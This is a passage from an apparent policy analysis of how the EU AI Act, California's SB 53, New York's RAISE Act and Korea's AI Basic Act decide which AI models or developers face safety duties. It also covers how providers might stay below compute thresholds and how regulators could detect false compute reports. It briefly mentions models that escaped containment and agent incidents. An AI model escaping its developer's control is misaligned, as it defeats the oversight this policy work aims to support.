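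The consequences of meeting the test also differ. Under the DMA, a company with strong arguments gets a fuller investigation. The AI Act has no such second stage, so the Commission would apply the same test to its final decision. Wolters Kluwer reports that all the companies that went through a fuller investigation kept the services concerned, including Microsoft's Bing and Edge and Apple's iMessage, out of the DMA. The Commission accepted Samsung's objection for its browser without an investigation. A gatekeeper also has six months after designation to comply, while an AI provider's duties have already begun.

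The AI Office could make up for the missing stage by running its own tests on the model whenever an objection is plausible but incomplete. Otherwise, a small provider that cannot afford thorough evaluations might lose a good case for lack of evidence.

### Designating a model

The Commission can designate a model on two legal bases. If a provider should have notified its model but did not, the Commission can designate the model under Article 52(1) and fine the provider. The duties apply from when the model met the condition. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold under Article 52(4) if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. In that case, the duties begin when the Commission informs the provider.

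For a designation under Article 52(4), the Commission must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

| Criterion in Annex XIII | What it can add |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | A rough idea of the model's size, though weak evidence of its ability |
| Quality or size of the training data | A possible explanation for high ability at low compute |
| Training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training | A way to judge models close to the threshold, or to estimate compute that the provider has not disclosed |
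| Types of input and output | A comparison with the best models of the same type, or attention to special types such as biological sequences |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, adaptability and access to tools | The most direct evidence of capability |
| Impact on the EU market through reach, which the law presumes at 10,000 registered business users in the Union | A reason to examine widely used models |
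| Number of registered end users | Evidence of use by the general public |

The annex does not weight the criteria, and the only number it gives is 10,000 business users. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, calls for an "overall assessment", so a model does not have to satisfy every criterion. The Commission can specify and update the criteria by delegated act.

Annex XIII's threshold of 10,000 registered business users is low. The Union has tens of millions of businesses, and a company that adds a modest language model to popular accounting software could quickly reach that many. The DMA uses the same figure for business users, but it counts only active ones and also requires 45 million monthly end users. Annex XIII requires only that the model has been made available to registered businesses.

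It is doubtful whether the Commission could designate a model solely because it reaches 10,000 businesses. Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities "or" impact, which suggests that impact alone could be enough. But reaching that many businesses creates a presumption only about the model's impact on the market. An accounting assistant of average ability would still hardly pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it. The Commission would be safer using the figure to choose which models to examine.

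A provider must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reassess a designation under Article 52(4). The request must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision, such as a large rise in the abilities of competing models. The Commission has to consider the request but may decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. Because only new reasons count, a provider that thinks the original decision was wrong has to challenge it in court.

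### Measuring reach

The number of business customers is a poor measure of how many people use a model. A model used by five employees at each of 10,000 firms has 50,000 users, but if each firm puts it in a chatbot for 1,000 customers, it has ten million. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, the Joint Research Centre's study, therefore defines reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model.

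The study proposes a "reach trigger" to address harms that grow with use, such as bias. Providers above an overall reporting threshold would report to the authority how much their models are used, including through user interfaces, such as chat websites, and through APIs, which let other companies' software call the model. The authority would then calibrate the level at which reach counts towards classification. The reporting threshold is meant to spare small providers from reporting while still covering widely used models.

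Counting people is easiest when they have accounts on the provider's own website. A provider that offers its model through an API may see a million requests from one customer without knowing whether they come from ten people or a hundred thousand. It could ask the customer, but someone who uses three products built on the same model would then be counted three times. If the model's parameters are published, the provider may not know who runs it. The definition also leaves out people who never interact with a model but are affected by it, such as job applicants whose letters it ranks.

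The EU already counts the users of online platforms and search engines. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026. But the Digital Services Act applies to a service, whereas the AI Act applies to the models behind it. OpenAI can replace the model in ChatGPT overnight, and the new model would have millions of users on its first day. A reach trigger would work better if providers also had to report expected use before such a release.

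Even with good figures on a model's reach, it makes more sense to use reach as a reason to require tests for bias and reliability than to impose all the duties of the stricter class. Those duties, set out in Article 55, suit models that might help with cyberattacks or escape their developer's control. For a widely used but weaker model, the authority would mostly want the tests.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

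The scientific panel can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert". Article 90 allows this if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The panel has to explain the facts and its reasons, and an alert does not oblige the Commission to designate the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but the Commission decides whether to do so.

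Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about concrete risks, although an alert that a model meets the conditions for classification seems a more natural reason for a designation. This mismatch should matter little in practice, because the Commission can respond to either type of alert by designating the model on its own initiative.

The Commission appointed the panel's experts in June 2026, ten months after providers' duties took effect. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. In the autumn, the panel contributed to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At that meeting, on 23 November, its members were still defining the scope of their first projects on evaluations and specific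 risks. No qualified alert has become public.

The panel could be most useful for models below the threshold, because the AI Office has few people to look for them. Outside researchers often test new models within days of release, so the panel could collect their results and tell the AI Office which models deserve a closer look.

### A model at 6 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a company releases a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 14.3 trillion tokens. Its pre-training took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the company did little further training. The model learned partly from the outputs of a stronger one, and its benchmark scores match those of the leading models. It can use a web browser and a command line. It has 14,000 registered business users in the Union.

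At 60% of the threshold, the model does not trigger the presumption, and its provider does not have to notify anyone unless further training adds more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

The model's capabilities may already place it in the stricter class. But without an official benchmark or passing score, the provider can plausibly claim not to know whether the extra duties apply, and will probably act as if they don't.

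The AI Office might learn of the model from published scores or from the scientific panel. It should then request the provider's documentation and run its own tests, including some with secret questions in case the public ones have leaked. If the results hold up, the case for designation under Article 52(4) is strong. The benchmarks and the tools indicate capability, and the use of a stronger model's outputs explains how the developer achieved that capability with so little compute. The 14,000 business users create a presumption of market impact.

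If the model in the example had only 300 business users, the Commission could still rely on its capabilities to designate it. A model with 14,000 business users but ordinary scores would have to be designated on the basis of its reach, and that designation would be much easier to challenge.

Article 52(4) is also a better basis than Article 52(1) here. Read literally, Article 52(1) requires providers to notify the Commission of any model with high-impact capabilities, but the Commission's guidelines limit that duty to models that meet a requirement leading to the presumption of such capabilities. The Commission could therefore hardly punish this provider for failing to notify it.

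If the company released the model on 1 January, and discovery, testing and a hearing took seven months, the designation would come on 1 August. People could use the model during those months even though nobody had enforced any duty to test it for dangers. If the company had published the parameters, the designation could not affect copies that others had already downloaded. The company could ask for reassessment from 1 February of the following year.

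### Designations in court

A provider can challenge a designation, or the rejection of its objection, in the General Court. The judges will check whether the Commission considered the relevant facts and explained its decision. In June 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) announced that the General Court had annulled Meta's designation as a gatekeeper for Marketplace, its classified ads service, but upheld it for Messenger. According to PwC's *Digital Markets Act*, the court annulled the Marketplace designation because the Commission had relied on data from the previous three years and ignored changes that Meta made shortly before the decision. The Commission had also explained its reasoning too poorly for Meta to understand it or for the judges to review it.

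AI providers update their models far more often than Meta redesigns Marketplace. The Commission therefore needs to state which version it tested and check, before it decides, whether a later update has changed the result.

An American case shows what can happen when an authority departs from its own guidance. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that can place a non-bank company under stricter supervision if its distress could threaten the financial system. The Council used numerical thresholds, including $50 billion in assets, to choose companies for individual study. In December 2014 it designated the insurer MetLife.

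In MetLife v Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016), federal district judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled that decision. She found that the Council's guidance had promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but the Council assumed that MetLife was in distress and did not acknowledge the change. It also had not properly estimated the losses that would follow and had refused to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed, but dropped the appeal in January 2018 under a new administration.

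EU courts also expect the Commission to follow its own guidelines or explain why it has not. They might not require an estimate of the provider's costs, since Annex XIII does not mention costs. But a decision that only lists a model's parameters, scores and users would be vulnerable to challenge. The Commission has to show how these facts make the model equivalent to the most advanced ones, which requires a reference model or some other standard of comparison.

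Court cases are slow compared with the development of AI. ByteDance got a judgment ten months after its designation because the Court agreed to speed up the case. Meta waited almost three years, and the Commission had withdrawn Marketplace's designation a year before the judgment, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026). Apple waited even longer, from its designation in September 2023 until the court upheld it in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, the largest training runs would grow about 80-fold in the time Meta waited.

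If the designation stays in force during the case, the delay harms the provider more than the public. ByteDance asked for interim measures, and the Court refused. Competitors can also sue. The browser company Opera did so in 2024 after the Commission decided not to designate Microsoft's Edge, and the General Court did not rule until 2 September 2026 (InfoEUROPA, *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-357/24 (Opera Norway v Commission)*, 2026). An AI company with expensive duties might challenge a decision to release a rival's model from them.

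Individual decisions let the Commission consider facts that no single number reflects, such as the tools a model can use or an unusual skill in biology. But this discretion means that a company cannot calculate in advance whether its model will be designated, and the Commission could be tempted to spare a European developer or avoid a dispute with a foreign government. The Commission could reduce both problems by announcing which test results will lead it to examine a model, while leaving the final decision open. Providers would then know when to expect an examination, and outsiders could see if the Commission failed to conduct one.

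### The missing public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, with an exception for intellectual property and trade secrets (European Commission, *Article 52*). That exception might justify leaving out an unreleased model, but hardly one that anyone can use. The Commission does not appear to have published the list by early December 2026, sixteen months after the duty took effect. No designation has been officially confirmed in public either.

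In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission also declined to say which versions of the models were available in the Union, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

The lack of a list causes practical problems. A company that heavily modifies someone else's model needs to know whether the original is in the stricter class, because this affects its own duties. Providers considering an objection cannot see which models above 10^25 FLOP the Commission has already released from the class. Researchers cannot check whether the Commission has overlooked a capable model below the threshold. Anyone can look up whether ChatGPT is a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, but no official list shows which of the models behind it have systemic risk under the AI Act.

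## Adding a test of the developer's size

Legislators can add a test of company size to a compute threshold, as New York did, or replace the threshold with such a test, as *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed. Under New York's law, a developer has the full set of duties only if it has trained a model above a compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. New York is preparing a public list of companies, while the EU has yet to publish its list of models with systemic risk.

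### Thresholds in American and Korean law

The main American and Korean thresholds are all 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure, but the terms for the models they cover differ. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) notes that the American executive order referred to "dual-use foundation models", that many researchers and some legislators say "frontier models", and that these terms are not synonyms.

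| Law | Threshold | What counts | Further condition | Who can change the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Integer or floating-point operations used in training | None | Secretary of Commerce, regularly as needed | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | 10^26, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Integer or floating-point operations used in training | Compute cost above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning | A state agency, yearly from 2027 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
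| SB 53 (California, 2025) | 10^26 | The same operations, in the original run and in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | The legislature, after yearly recommendations due from January 2027 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York, as amended in 2026) | 10^26 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations from 2028 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
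| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | 10^26 | Cumulative training compute | Most advanced technology, and a risk of widespread, significant impact on life, safety and fundamental rights | The government, at any time, by amending its decree | In force since 22 January 2026, with most fines deferred for at least a year |

The executive order's lower threshold covered models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences. These models are usually much smaller than language models but might help someone design a pathogen. No model released while the order was in force is publicly known to have exceeded the main threshold.

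California's Department of Technology reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires it to consider whether developers can work out before training if the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria are sensible and similar to those Heim and Koessler used to rate compute. However, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the European Commission can amend its threshold itself, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. If the department finds in its first review that the 10^26 threshold misses some of the best models, the threshold will stay the same until legislators pass another bill.

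New York's original bill combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul considered the bill too vague and agreed with the legislature to follow California's definitions. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the rulemaking power of the state's Department of Financial Services as broad. The department could probably use this power to decide how to count synthetic data, which the statute does not mention, but it could hardly replace the 10^26 threshold, which the statute sets.

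South Korea's further conditions concern the model rather than the company. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP can avoid the safety duties if the model does not use the most advanced technology. In the EU, the provider of such a model would have to object formally and succeed. The ministry's draft rules count all training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning, but let developers leave out computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the model's capabilities. BSA, the software industry's trade association, complained in its *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) that the draft does not define this phrase. A working group set up in March 2026 is expected to consider whether compute is still the right criterion. The government revised the decree in July, but the changes listed in MLex's *South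 Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) concern matters such as procurement and support for start-ups. In August, BSA still gave the threshold as 10^26 FLOP.

Korea uses company size to decide which foreign firms need a local representative. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* lists three alternative tests, none of which affects the safety duties: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million), revenue of 10 billion won from AI services, or a million daily users in Korea.

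In the United States, no federal threshold has replaced the one in the executive order. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal centre write and update a definition based on capabilities. Lawfare reports that the executive branch is considering a self-regulatory body for the industry, and proposes that the body's rules bind every frontier developer. The advocacy group ARI complains that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate.

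### Cost and revenue as second conditions

Critics of SB 1047 feared that its compute threshold would cover more and more ordinary models as chips became cheaper. The $100 million condition addressed this because it raises the effective threshold without the authorities having to act. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If the amount of computation per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, $100 million would buy about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP after 2.1 years and 5.7 × 10^26 after 4.2 years.

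A cost condition therefore suits a regulator who wants to cover only the largest training runs, but it makes the regulator even more likely to miss efficient models. At $2 per chip-hour, pre-training DeepSeek-V3 cost about $5.3 million, roughly 5% of SB 1047's minimum cost.

SB 53 uses revenue to divide developers into two tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from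 using its models internally.

The final text of the RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, adds a register. Large developers must file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and pay a proportionate share of the office's costs. These payments could spare New York a staff shortage like the one at the EU's AI Office. 김 (2026) reports in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, on the news site ZDNet Korea, that registration had begun by mid-November. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but they apparently face no fine for failing to do so, because the civil penalties apply only to large developers.

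Revenue is easy to audit, but it measures past sales. A laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it sells anything, and would then face only the lighter duties. A car manufacturer with a small AI laboratory would exceed the revenue threshold because of its car sales.

The state laws still attach most of their duties to individual frontier models. A developer that is large enough for California's heavier tier because of one enormous model does not have to publish a transparency report for an efficient model below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, however capable that model is. Anthropic has said that its models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP.

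### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would close this gap by basing the law's coverage on the company's characteristics. Their sample wording covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is illustrative, and legislators could count only spending on compute.

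They first argue that compute is a weak proxy. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model released in 2024, outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. They also expect training compute to become harder to count. Developers often restart failed training runs from an earlier point, and legislators would have to decide whether the repeated work counts. If models one day learn continuously while people use them, a rule that counts all training might have to include most of their use. And if a covered model produces a more efficient design, legislators would have to decide whether to cover a small model built on that design too.

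A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would avoid these problems, but it would give developers a reason not to look for such capabilities. This is a good objection to making test results the only trigger, but a weaker one to the EU proposals for capability tests, which would require providers to run prescribed benchmarks.

The stronger argument for testing a developer's size is that many risks do not come from a single model. A developer might fail to stop a foreign government from stealing a valuable algorithm, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its security systems. It might run hundreds of small models together as one system. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that does. Each might be fairly safe alone, but the two together are dangerous. A company might also use a powerful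 model internally, for instance to trade on financial markets, without releasing it.

American law already supervises banks and insurers as companies, because their products change quickly and a failure in a firm's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. Regulators approve each drug separately, because a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous through something its manufacturer does later. Frontier AI seems closer to banking, at least while the developer keeps running and updating the model, but once a developer has published a model's parameters, supervising the company does little to control the copies.

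Regulating companies would also make it less important to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, a question that takes up much of the Commission's guidelines. A covered company could report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in its systems, and report big decisions in between. It would not matter whether the company called a change an update or a new release. The regulator would still have to choose which versions to test.

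Companies are also easier to find than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier developers in the United States. They expect a spending test to need changing much less often than a compute threshold, but this may be too optimistic. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the cost of those runs is growing more than threefold a year. If research budgets grow at a similar rate, a $1 billion threshold will soon cover many more companies.

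### Small firms, corporate structure and accounting

A test of company size misses small firms with dangerous models. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and may need further legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous, but SB 53, which he signed a year later, also leaves them out.

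Caputo (2025) explains why concentrating on large companies used to work. When progress came from ever larger pre-training runs, regulators could follow the few companies that had the resources for such runs and roughly predict what the next models would be able to do. Caputo saw increasing evidence that this period was ending. Total training compute has kept growing since then, so new dangers probably still appear first at large companies, though smaller ones can catch up quickly.

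Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely. For models behind the frontier, they write, "we do not have any very good answer". Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' cooperation. They favour spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, but argue that the largest developers would need special supervision even then. This is a fair argument for regulating large companies, but not for dropping the rules that cover small ones.

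A company could also divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none spends more than $1 billion on it. The state laws address the simplest version of this by adding up the revenue of every firm under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording has no such clause, though they point out that courts and banking regulators have long experience with corporate groups. They also think evasion would be obvious in such a small industry.

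The accounting might cause more trouble than the corporate structure. A developer can use the same chips to train a model at night and answer customers' questions during the day, so someone would have to decide how much of their cost counts as research. Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition covers work meant to produce abilities "comparable to or surpassing" typical human cognition, which is open to much dispute. They are right that compute is difficult to count, but research spending may not be much easier.

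Even an exact total of a company's spending is weak evidence about any particular model. The company might spend $2 billion on a failed experiment, or divide it among twenty mediocre products. Total spending is therefore a poor reason to require an expensive evaluation of a particular model, and a spending test is best suited to duties that apply to the whole company, such as security, internal controls and regular reporting.

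### Three developers under three rules

Three hypothetical developers all offer their models in the EU and California. One is a small laboratory that distilled its model from a stronger one. Its model is unusually good at planning work with dangerous pathogens.

| | Established company | Start-up | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue last year | $8 billion | $40 million | $5 million |
| AI research spending | $3 billion | $600 million | $30 million |
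| Compute of its largest model | 8 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties | Basic duties, unless the model's capabilities qualify or the Commission designates it |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Lighter duties | Not covered |
| $1 billion spending test | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The established company is rich but trains efficiently. It has no duties as a frontier developer in California because it has trained no model with more than 10^26 FLOP. If it trained another model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP for internal research, it would become a large frontier developer there even without releasing the model. The EU's rules would not apply to that model as long as the company used it only for research. The spending test would cover the company whether or not it trained the model.

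The start-up has the largest model of the three and must meet the full set of EU duties, but it is too small to meet the spending test or fall into California's heavier tier. SB 1047 would have applied all its duties to the start-up, whatever its revenue, because the training run cost about $140 million at 2024 prices.

The revenue and spending tests can also take effect in different years. Suppose the start-up earns $600 million in 2027 and plans to spend $1.1 billion on research that year. California's heavier duties would begin in 2028, because they depend on the previous year's revenue. The spending test would apply from 2027, because it includes planned spending.

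A legislature could combine the two American approaches and cover any developer that has either trained a model above 10^26 FLOP or spent more than $1 billion on research. This rule would cover both the established company and the start-up, but it would still miss the small laboratory. An authority could cover that laboratory's model only by assessing the model's capabilities, as the Commission may under the AI Act.

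## Guarding against avoidance

A developer can also stay below a threshold on purpose. A provider that trains a model with 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP must evaluate it, secure it and report serious incidents. One that stops at 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP mostly has to keep records, although the two models would be almost identical. Economists call such a jump in duties a "notch" and the clustering of cases just below it "bunching".

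### When it pays to stay below the line

A developer just above the compute threshold gives up little performance by training with less compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) uses a scaling law under which 14.4% more compute lowers a model's loss by about 2%. By the same formula, cutting a run from 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to just under 10^25 would raise the loss by about 1.4%, which few users would notice. Renting the chips for such a run cost only about $7 million in 2024, so expert evaluations and tighter security could raise the total cost considerably.

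The leading developers are too far above the EU compute threshold to avoid it by training with slightly less compute. To get below it, xAI would have had to train Grok 4 with about 2% of the compute it used, which would have made the model much weaker.

The American thresholds of 10^26 are closer to the training compute of current leading models, but companies gain less by avoiding them. Once a company with enough revenue has trained one model above California's threshold, it has the heavier company-wide duties, and keeping its next model below the threshold exempts it only from the reports on that model.

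The EU's counting rules also reduce the benefit of stopping just below the threshold. The count continues for as long as the model exists, so a provider that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP can use only another 10^23 FLOP, about 1% of what it has already used, on later improvements before reaching the threshold. The Commission may also designate a model as having systemic risk even if it stays below the threshold.

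### French firms with 49 employees

French labour law has a similar notch at 50 employees. A firm that reaches that size must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee and start a profit-sharing plan, and it faces higher costs for collective dismissals. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined the tax records of about 2.2 million French firms a year from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on some 200,000 manufacturers. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but in France it bulged just below 50 employees and dropped sharply at 50. American data showed no such bulge.

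Their model explains which firms stay small. A firm prefers to stop at 49 workers if

α × f(49) − 49w > α × f(n) − τwn − F

where α is the manager's ability, f(n) the output of n workers under a manager of ability 1, and w the wage. On the right, n is the best size above the threshold, τ the factor by which the rules raise the cost of each worker, and F a fixed cost. In one illustration, a 1% increase in labour costs and a fixed cost of 7% of one worker's wage leave no firms between 49 and 60 workers. Better managers lose more by staying small, so their firms accept the rules and grow, much as the leading AI developers do.

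Garicano and colleagues estimated that the French rules cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. The tax estimate rests mainly on a shortage of firms at every size above the threshold, which arises because the cost of the rules rises with each worker. A purely fixed cost would produce only a cluster of firms below the threshold and a gap just above it. AI duties are closer to a fixed cost, since evaluating a model trained with 10^26 FLOP need not cost ten times as much as evaluating one trained with 10^25. If AI developers respond to the compute threshold, the effect should therefore appear mostly near it.

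### Looking for the same pattern in AI

It is still unclear whether AI developers bunch below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and the public data could hardly settle the question. Even in the French records, the bulge began at about 46 workers instead of exactly 49, partly because the various laws count employees differently. When Garicano and colleagues simulated a larger measurement error, the bulge almost disappeared.

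Errors in AI data are much larger. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP could easily be estimated at anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. There are also far fewer models than French manufacturers. Several models on Epoch AI's list have estimates just above 10^25, but errors this large make that weak evidence against bunching. Anthropic's statement about its models' compute is not evidence of bunching below 10^26 either, because many of the models were well below it.

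The AI Office could look for avoidance by comparing the training compute of models planned before December 2023, when negotiators agreed on the threshold, with that of later models. Providers of general-purpose models must document their training compute even if they are below the threshold, and the Office can ask for the documents. The exemption for open-source models without systemic risk would leave some gaps in the data.

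### Redesign, unclear counting and false reports

A provider may legally train a smaller or more efficient model to stay below the threshold, just as a French firm may stop at 49 workers to avoid the obligations that begin at 50. If the model is less capable as a result, the threshold has slightly reduced the risk. If it is just as capable, the threshold is at fault, and the Commission should designate the model or change the criteria rather than fine the provider.

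Sometimes the rules are unclear, for example on private synthetic data bought from another company or on small models distilled from a provider's own large one. Two honest companies could then report different totals. The right response is clearer guidance, early talks with the AI Office, and a duty to document assumptions. The Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches, so a provider that chose a reasonable reading and documented it should have little to fear.

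Better drafting cannot stop a provider from knowingly reporting a false total or hiding a model that it should have notified to the authority. The authority needs ways to check what providers tell it and penalties large enough to deter lying.

### Four weak points in the wording

Pistillo and Villalobos examined four techniques that can make a model more capable without a matching increase in its counted compute, and proposed a change to the rules for each. They wrote before the Commission issued its guidelines, and their work partly addressed the American executive order, which has since been revoked.

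| Technique | Proposed remedy | EU rules now |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a trained model | Count it once all rounds together exceed 15% of the original compute | All of it counts if the original provider does it; other companies have the one-third rule |
| Reusing a model to teach a new one | Cover the new model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold about tenfold | Neither remedy |
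| Expanding a trained model with new, untrained parts | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious | Training of old and new parts counts, but the threshold stays the same |
| Using more inference compute | Convert the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training and add it | Inference counts only when it serves training |

The 15% figure for fine-tuning comes from the scaling law mentioned above. Results in the underlying data vary by about 1%, so Pistillo and Villalobos looked for a 2% fall in loss to be reasonably sure that a model had improved:

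0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

This means 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up. They did not want to count all fine-tuning, because it usually takes less than 1% of the original compute and the model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

The EU's rule is stricter than this proposal for the original provider but looser for other companies. Adopting 15% would narrow the gap that lets a second company push a model past 10^25 FLOP without anyone having to notify. The gap would then start with original models trained with 8.7 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 7.5 × 10^24. But 15% is only the point at which a general improvement becomes measurable, and the paper cites a technique that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

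The evidence for lowering the threshold tenfold for reused models is mixed. In reinforcement learning experiments, a program trained with teachers matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. But several of the language-model examples show only that the new model is much smaller than its teacher, not that it performs as well. Where the paper compares language models of equal performance, the best distilled ones needed 60% less compute, which would justify a threshold of 4 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^24.

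The other remedy for reuse is to cover every student of a large teacher model, which requires no such estimate. But this would impose the full duties on even a tiny model trained on a leading model's outputs to summarise emails. A developer that trains on another company's outputs may also not know how much compute was used to train the teacher.

The EU already prevents developers from avoiding the threshold through the simplest form of expansion, in which the old and new training are each below the threshold but together exceed it. However, it makes no allowance for the compute that expansion saves, which Pistillo and Villalobos put at 20% to 76%. If allowances were combined, a model that both learned from a teacher and grew from a smaller model would have a threshold of only 10^25 × 0.1 × 0.24 = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a little above the line for general-purpose models.

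For inference, the paper gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that would normally use about 10^11 FLOP per request. If its developer uses 10^15 instead, the paper counts the extra as a hundredfold increase in training compute, which puts the model at 10^26. (The paper calls the increase in inference a thousandfold, but it is ten-thousandfold.) The conversion differs by task, and Pistillo and Villalobos concede that authorities would struggle to monitor the hundreds of models this could involve. A more practical rule might cover only the highest inference setting the provider itself offers, since the provider controls that setting and knows it before release.

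The guidelines thus include most of the remedies that add up computation but none that adjust for the computation a technique saves. This is mostly sensible, because a provider can calculate total computation in advance but cannot know how much a technique will save. Reuse is the most serious omission, since distillation is so common. The AI Office could at least ask providers of models just below the threshold whether those models learned from a stronger one, and test the models that did.

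### Finding false or missing reports

A provider can underreport the compute used for a model that the AI Office knows about, or fail to declare a model at all. Erben and colleagues reviewed ways to detect both. Some of these methods need no new law, while others would require powers that the Commission lacks or help from other countries.

| Means | What it can reveal | Does EU law permit it today? |
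|---|---|---|
| Cross-checking the provider's own figures | A total that does not fit the chips, model size or energy used | Yes, through requests for information |
| Comparing compute with performance | A model that is unusually good for its reported compute | Yes |
| Cloud companies' records | The most compute a customer could have used | Yes if the provider supplies them; no clear power to demand them from the cloud company |
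| Identity checks on large cloud customers | Who rents enough chips for a large run | The AI Act does not require them |
| Register of large clusters | Who could train a large model | Yes from public information; the AI Act creates no duty to register |
| Whistleblowers | Either kind of false reporting | Yes, with legal protection |

#### Checking the figures against each other

Under Article 53 and Annex XI, a model's technical documentation must include its training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption. Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation and other information, so the AI Office can make its own estimate of the training compute.

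Suppose a provider reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its chips used 10 gigawatt-hours of electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so that much electricity would power about 14.3 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, those chips would have performed 2.0 × 10^25 operations. The reported total would be right only if utilisation was about 18%, which is below the usual range, or if much of the electricity went to work that does not count towards the total, such as failed experiments. The Office could ask the provider to show which explanation applies.

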